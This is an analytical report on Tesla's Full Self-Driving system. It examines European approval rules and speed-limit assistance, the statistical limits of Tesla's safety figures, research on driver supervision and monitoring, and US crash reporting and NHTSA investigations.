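| Share in towns | At least 25% | 5–10% |
| Share in the dark | At least 15% | At least 10% |
| Limit correct for | 90% of the distance, and 80% on each type of road | More than 80% of the distance |
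| Consequence of failing | No approval | Lost points |

Both tests are meant to catch wrong speed limits, but both allow some errors. Under the EU rule, a car may show the wrong limit for 20% of the distance it drives in towns. If 30 km/h zones and home zones made up less than 20% of the urban route, the car could get every one wrong and still pass. In the Euro NCAP drive, it could get every urban limit wrong and still be right for 90% of the distance. A second Euro NCAP measure is based on changes of limit instead of distance, which gives towns more weight.

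The EU rule is also limited to signs that are undamaged and in clear view for at least a second, without fog, heavy rain, snow or blinding sun. Where a limit depends on conditions such as the time of day, the car may ignore them and assume the most common limit, so failing to recognise an active school zone doesn't count against it. Euro NCAP gives points for handling conditional limits, but relies on the manufacturer's own evidence.

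The European Commission states in the preamble to the EU rule that a numerical sign on the road should always take precedence over other information in the car. The Tesla in Brussels that read 30 and then displayed 50 appears to have gone against this principle if its map caused the change. This is less clear if the software treated the zone as having ended. The rule also requires a question mark beside any limit the car is only assuming, and free map updates at least once a year until the car is seven years old.

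The rules allow cars to exceed the speed limit by design. The driver can switch speed assistance off until the next start. When cruise control takes the car above the limit, the car must either slow down or give a visual and an audible warning, and the sound may last no more than five seconds. Euro NCAP is slightly more permissive and accepts offsets of up to 10 km/h.

These rules also leave a gap for blinded cameras. The car must warn the driver if something blocks the sensor that reads road signs, but the European Commission exempts temporary causes such as sun glare.

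### Regulation 171 and the exemption for new technology

Before a carmaker can sell a Level 2 system in Europe, a national authority has to approve it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the general requirements and took effect that September. Approval depends on an audit of the carmaker's documents, tests on a track and on public roads, and monitoring by the carmaker after sale. The audit is meant to cover situations that testers can't stage. The carmaker declares the conditions in which the system works, and the authority checks whether the design and the testing support that declaration.

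The requirements use three wordings that differ in strictness. "Shall" means the system must do something in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances that prevent the system from doing it. "Shall be designed to" applies where performance is hard to measure directly, so the authority examines the design. One missed obstacle on the road therefore doesn't show that a system breaches its approval.

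UNECE accepts that these systems may fail to recognise some conditions and that their manoeuvres may not follow every country's traffic rules, as when FSD tried to overtake on Belgian cycle streets. The regulation relies on the driver to make up for these failures, so the safety of an approved system depends on how well the driver supervises it.

FSD does not meet Regulation 171 in full, so it needed an exemption. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law lets a national authority approve technology that conflicts with existing rules, in these steps:

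1. The maker explains the conflict and supplies test results proving at least the same level of safety as the rules would have ensured.
2. The authority may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country.
3. Other countries may choose to accept it.
4. The European Commission decides for the whole EU after a vote by the member states. If it refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

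Tesla requested five exemptions. The first two let FSD begin manoeuvres by itself, on motorways and elsewhere, without requiring hands on the wheel as long as a camera can monitor the driver. The other three let it begin manoeuvres even after a warning to an inattentive driver, corner harder, and exceed the detected speed limit to suit traffic. Tesla argues that a network trained on human driving doesn't fit rules written for deterministic software. None of the five concerns obstacle detection.

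RDW approved FSD on this basis in April 2026. In October 2026, Reuters reported on emails about pressure from Tesla over the review. Pressure to decide is a good reason to publish the test results in enough detail for outsiders to check them, although it is not evidence that a regulator lowered its standards.

In Article 39, "the same level of safety" refers to the safety that the waived rules would have provided, which suggests comparing FSD with a Level 2 system that obeys all of Regulation 171. But Tesla mainly compares FSD with manually driven Teslas. FSD could be safer than manual driving and still be less safe than a version that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

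### What 793,000 miles without a collision can prove

Tesla reports that its engineering cars drove more than 793,000 miles (about 1.28 million km) with FSD in eight European countries, with no collision caused by FSD's performance. If collisions happen independently at a steady rate of r per mile, the probability of none in m miles is

P(none) = e^(−r·m)

The highest collision rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time. Setting P, the probability of a clean record, to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/m, where r is the collision rate and m is the number of miles driven. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 793,000 miles without a collision, the true rate could be as high as one collision per 264,000 miles, at 95% confidence.

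American police record about six million crashes a year over about three trillion miles of driving, or one per half a million miles. A system that crashed at that rate would have a 20% chance of finishing 793,000 miles without a collision. The record is encouraging, but it can't show that FSD is better than an ordinary driver.

Tesla's European test provides almost no evidence about the risk of death. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even a system as dangerous as the average driver would probably cause no deaths in a test of that length. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

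In 2025, 56% of the European test miles were on motorways and only 41,616 miles were on local access roads, which typically have limits under 30 km/h. Having no collisions over that distance is compatible with a collision rate of one per 14,000 miles, about what an average American drives in a year.

Trained drivers were supervising, and the result counts collisions, not the times a driver prevented one. Whether a collision was "caused by FSD's performance" is also partly Tesla's judgement. The software presumably changed during the programme, so some of the miles were driven on versions nobody will use again, and the record could be better or worse than the current version would achieve.

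### Over 230,000 tests on fixed routes

In a second European study, engineers drove set routes through six cities and scored how FSD handled each traffic light, roundabout, crossing and similar feature. Tesla reports more than 230,000 of these encounters, with a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. FSD passed 99.2% of junction tests, 99.7% of crosswalk tests and 99.9% of tests that required yielding to cyclists.

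A 98.9% success rate in 6,974 roundabout tests means about 77 failures, or one in every 91 roundabouts. At that rate, someone who drives through four roundabouts a day would see a failure about every three weeks. Tesla classes none of the failures as safety-critical, so most were presumably errors such as hesitating or taking the wrong exit, but a driver still has to notice each one to know that it is harmless.

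The rule of three gives an upper limit of about one safety-critical event per 77,000 encounters. At 50 encounters a day per car, that limit would be one event every four years for a single car, or about 650 a day across a million cars.

These limits assume that each encounter is a separate trial. On a fixed route, though, the car meets the same roundabout again and again, and software that handled it well on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday. If each place is tested m times and results at the same place have a correlation of ρ, the tests are worth only

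n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With 50 passes through each roundabout and a correlation of 0.2, both invented for illustration, the 6,974 tests would be worth about 650. The failure rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%.

Fixed routes have the advantage that the same roads can be driven in different weather and at different times, and Tesla breaks down the results by both. They are suited to testing how a system handles features that stay in one place, but a deer or a fallen tree will appear on the route only by chance.

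### Comparing FSD with other driving

Only the customer fleet covers enough distance to measure serious crashes. Tesla logged about 1.9 billion miles with FSD on HW4 cars in North America in 2025, and 25 billion in manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as AEB. Compared with those cars, FSD had 69% fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector roads and 40% fewer on local access roads. Minor collision rates were 48–59% lower across all road types.

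With this much driving, chance can't explain differences of that size, but the two groups of miles may not be alike. Tesla separates the results by type of road, which matters because 63% of FSD miles were on motorways, compared with 46% of manual ones. It acknowledges that it doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, which may affect when drivers choose to use FSD. It describes the results as associations, not causal estimates like those from a randomised experiment.

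An invented example shows how much a difference in driving conditions could matter. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles in easy conditions and five times per million in difficult ones, whoever is driving. If 5% of FSD miles and 40% of manual miles are difficult, FSD has 1.2 crashes per million miles and manual driving has 2.6. FSD then looks 54% safer even though it makes no difference. If 10% of FSD miles and 20% of manual miles are difficult, and crashes are three times as frequent in difficult conditions, the false advantage is only 14%. Drivers would have to be very selective about when they use FSD to produce all of Tesla's result, but some selection is likely.

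Drivers also take over when a situation looks dangerous, which prevents some of the crashes that FSD would have had. The collision rate therefore measures FSD and its driver together. Tesla considers this the right measure, and argues that judging the system on its manoeuvres alone would misrepresent how it is designed to be safe. That is a fair point about the risk to other road users. But the collision rate doesn't show how often FSD misses an obstacle, because if FSD misses a deer and the driver brakes in time, there is no collision to count.

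The cars in the two groups may also differ, because Tesla limits the FSD group to HW4 cars but describes no such limit for the manual group, which probably includes older cars. The reductions reach 71–90% in Tesla's comparison with Teslas that have no active safety features, but that comparison is even weaker because those are mainly early Model S and Model X cars.

Tesla also reports 74–84% fewer AEB activations with FSD than in manual driving. Fewer emergencies would produce that result, but so would missed detections, because AEB doesn't activate for an obstacle that neither it nor FSD registers. A low count is therefore not evidence of safety with respect to missed detections.

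The best argument for fleet data is that only a fleet encounters enough rare obstacles. Human drivers would have roughly 640 to 1,270 collisions with large animals over 1.9 billion miles. That distance would also include much fog, glare and debris that no laboratory reproduces. Tesla groups its collisions by severity and road type. If it also published them by object struck and visibility, the data could show whether FSD hits fewer deer than human drivers do.

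## Whether a supervising driver can catch the failure

Tests and approval rules leave many failures to the driver, on the assumption that a person watching the road will step in when the car speeds or fails to brake. To do so, the driver has to be watching, notice the error, realise that the system won't correct it, and still have time to act. If each of these four conditions held 95% of the time, given the ones before it, the driver would catch about 81% of failures.

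An attentive driver is better placed to catch some of the five failures than others:

| Failure | Can a watching driver notice the error? | Will the driver expect the car to correct it? | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit | Only by knowing the real limit, because the screen shows another | The driver may see nothing to correct | Usually plenty |
| Limit exceeded by design | Yes, from the speed and the limit on the screen | Not if the driver chose the setting | Usually plenty |
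| Object not recognised | The obstacle is visible, but the software's error is not | Yes, until it is late | A few seconds at most |
| Camera unable to see | The fog or glare is visible, but often not what is behind it | Yes, if the car has coped with fog before | Often too little |
| Object sensed but not braked for | The obstacle is visible, perhaps on the screen too | Yes, especially if the screen shows it | A few seconds at most |

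### Why attention may fall as the system improves

The central difficulty is what human-factors researchers call the irony of automation. According to *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), better automation leads drivers to pay less attention and makes them less able to resume control. Drivers learn from experience, so a system that makes a mistake every 10 miles gives them practice at catching mistakes on every trip. If the system makes a mistake every 10,000 miles, an average American driver is reminded that it can fail only about once every nine months.

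Better software can make the car safer even if the driver becomes less attentive. The crash rate is roughly the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share the driver misses. Suppose an update cuts errors from one per 1,000 miles to one per 10,000, but the driver now misses 10% of them instead of 2%. Crashes fall from one per 50,000 miles to one per 100,000, so a tenfold reduction in errors only halves the crash rate. If the driver missed 20%, the crash rate would be the same as before the update.

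*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studied how this adaptation develops. In two simulator experiments, 45 people drove a 25-minute urban commute five times, with a day or two between drives. In one experiment, the Level 2 system handled everything until it failed without warning. In the other, it also reached limits at which it asked the driver to take over four seconds before it switched off. Drivers who met these limits adjusted their trust and were better at continuing to monitor the road and at intervening. Even so, the researchers describe the number of critical responses to the failures without warning as alarming. These responses occurred although a camera system was monitoring the drivers' gaze.

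The participants had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach and were in no physical danger, so they may have been more careless than they would be on a real street. But real drivers have far more than five drives to get used to a system. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is based on interviews with 17 FSD users, several of whom used FSD for at least 90% of their driving. Nkusi and colleagues also cite four-week field trials on motorways in which drivers became more likely to be distracted and to take their hands off the wheel as the weeks passed. Those trials used systems from 2017, which mostly had weaker monitoring than current ones.

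Hands-off driving may add to the problem. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a study of warnings in Level 2 cars, summarises earlier evidence that drivers look less at the centre of the road and at places where danger may appear when their hands are off the wheel.

### What driver monitoring measures

A driver-monitoring system usually has a camera facing the driver and software that estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. Sensors in the steering wheel may also detect touch or small turning forces. When the driver looks away from the road, the software starts a timer and issues a warning when it runs out. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings become louder and more frequent. Tesla describes a final "Take Over Immediately" stage, after which the car slows to a complete stop.

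UN Regulation 171 calls for a warning when the driver has looked away for more than five seconds. Euro NCAP also counts repeated glances and expects a warning when the driver has looked away from the road for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period. Nkusi and colleagues built both rules into their simulator. Drivers could cancel the warning for a single long glance by looking back at the road for 0.2 seconds, but had to look back for two seconds to cancel the warning for repeated glances.

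A car at 110 km/h covers 153 m in five seconds. A driver could look down just as a broken-down van came into view 150 m ahead, and hit it before the regulation required any warning. A limit shorter than five seconds would detect more inattention, but it would produce more warnings for drivers who were only checking a mirror or a junction.

Monitoring also can't measure whether the driver understands what is happening. A camera can detect that the driver's eyes are on the road, but not whether the driver is thinking about the road, has noticed a new speed limit, or has a foot near the brake. A driver who would be slow to intervene may therefore still look attentive.

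In March 2024, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers rated these safeguards in 14 Level 2 systems. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor, including Tesla's Autopilot and FSD. The institute assessed more than gaze detection. For example, it marked systems down for changing lanes without the driver's consent. Makers have since updated their software, so the individual grades are out of date. Like Euro NCAP's grade for assisted driving, these ratings assess how the safeguards are designed and how they respond in set tests, which is easier to measure than whether owners are still attentive after a year.

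### The driver who said he was asleep

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a stretch of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, where police had closed several lanes after a fatal crash. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* describes dashcam footage of the car passing flares and cones and hitting the back of a parked California Highway Patrol car. Two officers standing behind the patrol car ran clear. Two others inside it were seriously injured but left hospital the next day. The Tesla's driver, who was not drunk, told officers he had been asleep while using FSD.

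That is the driver's own account, and EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026) notes that reports differ on whether FSD was active. The Highway Patrol is investigating, and the car's data should show whether it was. If FSD was on, it drove through a marked closure into a stationary vehicle, and the monitoring did not wake the driver or stop the car in time. He may have fallen asleep only seconds earlier, leaving too little time for the full sequence of warnings, or the software may not have recognised that his eyes were closed. If FSD was off, this was an ordinary crash caused by a sleepy driver.

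The Highway Patrol released the video hoping to warn drivers who take chances with these systems, according to Viviani (2026) in *Dashcam*. A warning may persuade some people not to set out tired, but once a driver has fallen asleep, only the monitoring system can still act.

### Tesla's evidence that drivers pay attention

Tesla reported to European authorities that FSD made 513 million lane changes in North America between 6 October and 5 December 2025. The monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of them, and a request to look at the road before 0.6%. Tesla concludes from these figures that drivers were highly attentive.

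The percentage is small, but it amounts to 13 million lane changes in two months. If those seven seconds were typical of driving with FSD, warnings would come about once every 280 seconds, or nearly five minutes, and requests to look at the road about once every 19 minutes. The true intervals are probably longer, because one warning can last several seconds and so appear in more than one seven-second window. Even then, warnings would be frequent enough that whether distraction is rare, as Tesla describes it, depends a good deal on how one counts it.

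The absence of a warning is also weak evidence of attention. A driver who looks at a phone for less time than the system allows gets no warning, and neither does one who stares ahead while thinking about work. Tesla's figure therefore includes only lapses that met its own thresholds. Tesla used the North American monitoring system for this study, so the percentage may not apply to Europe.

Tesla also reports 67% fewer fatigue events on highways with FSD than in manual driving. Its monitoring system recorded 701 events in 1.58 million miles with FSD (0.44 per 1,000 miles) and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles of manual driving (1.34 per 1,000 miles). The gap is too large to be due to chance, and Tesla's explanation, that FSD makes driving less tiring, is plausible. But the FSD sample covers only about 0.13% of the highway miles owners drove with FSD in 2025, and, as with its collision rates, Tesla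 did not control for the time of day. This could distort the result in either direction, since some owners may prefer to drive manually at night, while others may switch FSD on because they are tired.

Drowsiness may be measured differently when FSD is on than when the driver steers by hand. Tesla says its drowsiness warning uses the cabin camera and responds to "fatigued driving patterns". A tired person steering by hand may drift and correct, but a driver doesn't produce that pattern while FSD is steering. If the detector relies partly on steering, it will detect less fatigue with FSD on, even if drivers are just as tired.

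In a third analysis, of 28,307 lane changes in Europe, drivers using FSD checked a mirror, a side window or the screen beforehand about 92% of the time. Drivers in manual control did so for 91% of lane changes to the left and 81% to the right. The analysis used Tesla's trained drivers in its engineering cars, although Tesla says that drives with untrained people gave consistent results. The finding is reassuring about lane changes, which the car signals with its indicator, but it doesn't show that drivers would notice a log in the road, which comes with no such signal.

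### Watching the obstacle and waiting for the car to brake

Even a driver looking straight at an obstacle may not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving behind another car, the car in front changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders to supervise had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limitations did not prevent the crashes.

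The researchers call this an expectation mismatch: the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. With 76 drivers, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%, and people on a test track may assume that they will be kept safe. But the behaviour fits the cross-country drive that ended on a steel ramp, in which the driver seems to have waited for FSD to react. A driver whose car has braked for the last thousand stopped vehicles also has good reason to expect it to brake for the next one.

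Drivers can still react late when they have been told that the system will not brake. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a simulated town by day and after dark, both manually and with a hands-off Level 2 system. They told the participants that the system could not respond to any hazard. In manual driving, most participants reacted before a potential hazard became a real one, for example while a pedestrian was still walking towards the road. With the system on, they tended to react only once the danger had developed. They also detected hazards later after dark than by day.

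In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures, in which the system misses a hazard and gives no warning. They put 48 drivers through six of these in a simulator, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and a vehicle pulling out. In 32 of the 218 events they analysed, about 15%, the driver did not take over at all. On average, drivers took over with 1.1 seconds to spare, and they did worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first.

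The 85% success rate probably overstates how often drivers would avoid a collision. The simulator paused as soon as a driver pressed the brake or turned the wheel far enough, and the researchers counted that as avoiding the hazard. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 15 m in 1.1 seconds and needs 12 m to stop when braking hard on a dry road, so the average takeover would have been only just early enough. The participants had also practised a silent failure beforehand. Other experiments also prepare participants for failures. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), which staged a silent failure involving a motorcycle, warned its participants that the system might detect objects wrongly and cause collisions, a reminder that owners don't get before an ordinary drive.

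Wang and colleagues also tested whether information projected onto the windscreen could help. Boxes around detected objects improved drivers' awareness of the situation, because a pedestrian without a box was one the system had missed. A line showing the car's planned path mainly increased trust, which can be a drawback when the car is about to fail. Neither display had a clear direct effect on whether drivers took over. FSD drivers can't rely much on the car's screen to spot missed objects, because Tesla cautions that it may not show everything the software takes into account.

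### A time budget at 110 km/h

Suppose that an attentive driver sees the broken-down van from 150 m away on a dry motorway. From the moment the driver decides to brake, it takes 1.5 seconds for the brakes to act at full strength. If w is the time the driver spends noticing that the van is stationary and waiting for the car to respond, the car stops in time if

v·(w + 1.5) + v²/(2a) ≤ 150 m

With v at 30.6 m/s and a at 8 m/s², w can be at most 1.5 seconds. Beyond that, the result gets worse very quickly:

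| Time spent noticing and waiting | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Stops 30 m before the van |
| 1.0 s | Stops 15 m before the van |
| 1.5 s | Stops almost touching it |
| 2.0 s | Hits it at 56 km/h |
| 2.5 s | Hits it at 80 km/h |
| 3.0 s | Hits it at 98 km/h |

Waiting is risky because a working system may brake later than a cautious person would. A car that brakes firmly, at 5 m/s², can start braking as late as 93 m from the van. The driver reacts more slowly and has to decide by 104 m. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore passes the last safe moment before the car has done anything unusual. If the system normally slowed at 3 m/s², it would have to start about 156 m away, and the driver would know almost at once that something was wrong. Early, gentle braking improves safety by making a failure to brake easier to notice.

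On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², a driver who decides to brake the instant the van appears still hits it at about 36 km/h. In fog, the van may not be visible until it is much closer than 150 m, and the car's warning that its cameras are impaired may come too late to help.

Published reaction times suggest that 1.5 seconds is a moderate assumption. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were occupied with other tasks. With a takeover time of 2.72 seconds, a driver who began responding when the van first appeared would stop about 9 m short of it. However, many takeover studies measure the time from an explicit request to take over, and a car that has failed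 to detect the van would not issue one.

A driver can sometimes steer around the van if the next lane is free and their hands are ready. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* tested 32 people in a simulator whose system reached its limit on a bend. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they had to return their hands to the wheel, and all of them entered the oncoming lane. When the car braked for no reason, 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator, although the researchers had given half the group a manual-style description of the system.

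Evidence from real roads is somewhat more encouraging. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, and examined 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. Drivers often stepped in without being asked. They were more likely to do so when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted, which suggests they compare the car's driving with their own.

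The danger can continue after the driver takes over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. At 110 km/h, a car covers 37 m in that time.

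Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand. In 323, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in about 30% of those the vehicle was visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded data. These look like missed detections that a driver caught, although the recordings don't show which part of the system was at fault. The driver's success rate can't be calculated from this collection, because it contains only takeovers and so leaves out drivers who never reacted. Some of the recordings come from volunteers using openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners install themselves, and these volunteers may be more alert to a system's faults than most drivers.

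### Speeding leaves time but may give no sign

A driver usually has much longer to correct a car's speed. A Tesla doing 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone takes about 41 seconds to cover 500 m, and the driver can slow down at any point. But the driver may see no reason to if the screen wrongly shows a limit of 50 and the correct sign was visible for only a few seconds at the start of the street. A driver who missed it while checking the mirror has only local knowledge to go on. The extra time also doesn't help if a child steps out before the driver has slowed down.

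In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, published a video of a driver stopped for going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* takes its title from the driver's explanation and identifies the system as FSD. The police replied that driver assistance does not replace the driver. If the car had detected the 45 mph limit, a speed profile or the surrounding traffic probably took it 19 mph over, and the driver could have seen on the screen that it was speeding. If it had detected 65, the screen would have looked normal. Either way, the driver had time to read the sign and slow down, so the police position is fair in practice as well as in law.

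A driver who doesn't believe he is driving is unlikely to check the sign, though, and he may believe this partly because of the makers' own messages. Richman (2026), in *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*, notes that California ruled the name "Full Self-Driving" false advertising, and that Elon Musk has told drivers they can text while using the system.

### Responsible in law, able in practice

Regulators and makers largely agree that the driver is responsible. RDW, the Belgian authorities and the Parker police all say so, and Tesla describes the driver's responsibility as the core of the system's safety philosophy. A clear rule is useful in practice because drivers would have less reason to watch the road if they could blame the car.

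In its *Briefing* (2026) on proposed UN rules that would let Level 2 systems begin more manoeuvres by themselves, ETSC objects that drivers are expected to do more than people can. It argues that these systems are taking over more of the driving while the human remains legally responsible, and that "looking ahead" is not the same as being mentally engaged. It says drivers at junctions, roundabouts and crossings have little or no chance to override the car unless they already have a foot on the brake.

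A calculation supports that last point. If a car pulls out into a junction at 2 m/s², it moves more than 2 m before a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time can brake, enough to put its bonnet in a cyclist's path. The evidence for ETSC's wider argument is less clear. The test-track and simulator results support it, but the thousands of takeovers recorded on real roads show that supervision prevents some crashes. Nobody has measured what share of dangerous errors drivers catch in ordinary use.

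A jury can find a driver clearly at fault and still hold the carmaker partly responsible if its system made the driver's error more likely or more dangerous. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did so over a 2019 crash in Florida. A Model S on Autopilot, with cameras and radar, ran through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her companion. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The verdict does not bind other courts, and Autopilot is a simpler system than FSD.

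The opposite case, in which a driver watches the road but trusts the car, is harder to judge legally. In the time budget, a driver who sees the van and trusts the car for two seconds hits the van at 56 km/h. A court could well find that driver negligent because the manual said to be ready at all times, yet more than a quarter of the drivers on the test track behaved in much the same way or worse. For this reason, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* argues that courts and accident experts should reconsider what reaction they expect from someone supervising a Level 2 system. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* argues instead that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or ensure that the driver has no doubt about when to act.

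## How failures are reported and corrected after sale

Manufacturers and regulators can only correct failures they know about, and they hear mostly about those that end in a crash. When a driver brakes in time for a deer that the system failed to detect, usually nobody outside the car learns of the failure.

### How a failure becomes known

Owners can complain to NHTSA about any problem they notice, including a car that speeds or brakes for a shadow. They are less likely to report a wrong speed limit, because drivers who trust the number on the screen don't notice the error. Videos mostly show dramatic failures. Police investigate crashes involving cars of every make, but an officer may never learn that driver assistance was on.

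The best evidence is usually telemetry, the data a car sends back to its maker. Makers differ greatly in how much they collect, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. If two makers each have 100 serious crashes with assistance on, but the first learns of 95 and the second learns of 20, the second looks almost five times safer. Tesla's cars send back a lot of data, so raw counts probably make Tesla look worse than it is.

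Until 2021, NHTSA relied on a general early-warning system for defects. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this system was inadequate because makers reported only once a quarter, could leave out a death unless someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify which cars had driver assistance.

### What American makers have to report

NHTSA now requires reports of individual crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, a maker must report a crash on a public road if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and at least one of these things happened:

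- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car
- an airbag deployed in any vehicle involved

The maker has five days to report the crash after first hearing of it, even if its only information is an unverified claim from a customer or a newspaper. A late or false report can cost the maker up to $27,874 a day. Before June 2025, makers also had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA kept that requirement only for more highly automated systems, such as those in driverless taxis.

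Many of the failures described so far fall below these thresholds:

| What happens with a Level 2 system on | Must the maker report it? |
|---|---|
| Car does 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone without crashing | No |
| Driver brakes for a deer the car has missed | No |
| Car hits a log and damages its underside, with no airbag deployment or hospital visit | No |
| Car brakes for a shadow and the car behind dents its bumper | No |
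| Car brakes for a shadow and an airbag deploys in the car behind | Yes |
| Car hits a stopped lorry and someone goes to hospital | Yes |

The collision with the steel ramp on the cross-country drive would not by itself have required a report.

In 2026, several organisations and individuals asked NHTSA to collect more data, including near-misses and mileage, and to have makers' reports independently checked. The agency declined in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It argued that reporting near-misses would add to makers' workload, that minor collisions are less likely to reveal a defect, and that verification would delay reports. It already expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year from 43 makers.

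The objection about workload has some merit. If drivers took over from FSD once every 100 miles, the 1.9 billion miles that Tesla logged on HW4 cars in 2025 would include 19 million takeovers, most of them harmless. NHTSA would have to filter them, for example by counting only those in which the driver braked hard. Reporting mileage would take much less work, since Tesla already publishes some, and without it nobody can turn a count of crashes into a rate. NHTSA replies that the order is meant to give early warning, not to compare makers, and that it can ask for mileage once it investigates. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation.

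### An investigation into red lights and wrong lanes

Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a defect, as someone did over Tesla's robotaxis in school zones, and the agency can also open an investigation on its own. It first conducts a preliminary evaluation of whether there may be a defect. If it finds enough evidence that the problem may be real and significant, it moves on to an engineering analysis (Land Line, *NHTSA investigates Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature*, 2026). *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this second stage as a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall. The manufacturer can act without waiting for this process, and the law requires it to report a safety defect itself.

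On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25012 into traffic violations committed with FSD engaged. The evaluation covers about 2.9 million Teslas. According to *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025), the agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Owners sent 44 of the reports, and only three of those involved a crash. Just 11 of the 58 were mandatory crash reports, so NHTSA would have known much less without the owners' complaints.

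Most of the reports concerned cars that ran red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. Some owners said the screen showed the wrong colour for the light, which suggests the system misread it. In other cases the car stopped completely at a red light and then drove on. It may have recognised the light but responded wrongly, much as the Tesla in Brussels read 30 and displayed 50.

Drivers are responsible for obeying the law, so NHTSA is looking particularly at whether FSD breaks traffic laws too suddenly for them to prevent it. Some of the cars appeared to move into an opposing lane with little warning.

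By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla for logs and video, and for a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation. This material should include how the software classified the traffic light and what it planned to do, which would help distinguish recognition failures from decision failures. NHTSA also asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

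Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer, but asked for more time on most of the questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives Tesla's reasons, including the Christmas holidays and two other large NHTSA requests at the same time. Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand. Its keyword search had also found many unrelated records, so this figure is not a count of violations. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February.

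Tesla expected to work through about ten relevant incidents a week and to need a second extension. At that rate, 80 incidents would take eight weeks. If one in twenty of the 8,313 records were relevant, the work would take about ten months.

The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek counted it among three federal inquiries into FSD. NHTSA has announced no upgrade or closure since, so PE25012 appears to still be a preliminary evaluation after almost 14 months. This is not unusually slow for NHTSA, whose preliminary evaluation of crashes in poor visibility took 17 months and whose investigation into false braking lasted over four years. Tesla updates its software much more often than NHTSA completes investigations, so by the time NHTSA reaches a conclusion, many cars will be running a version it has not studied.

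### Late, missing and redacted reports

A crash report is most useful while the evidence is fresh. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had submitted some crash reports "several months or more" after the crashes, according to Claims Journal. At the time, reports were due within one or five days of the maker learning of the crash. Tesla told NHTSA that the delays came from a data collection problem it had since fixed. In its October letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA described the late reports as "numerous".

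Other crashes may not have been reported at all. During the investigation into poor visibility, Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes with FSD. NHTSA concluded that this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Nobody has published an estimate of how many crashes may be missing.

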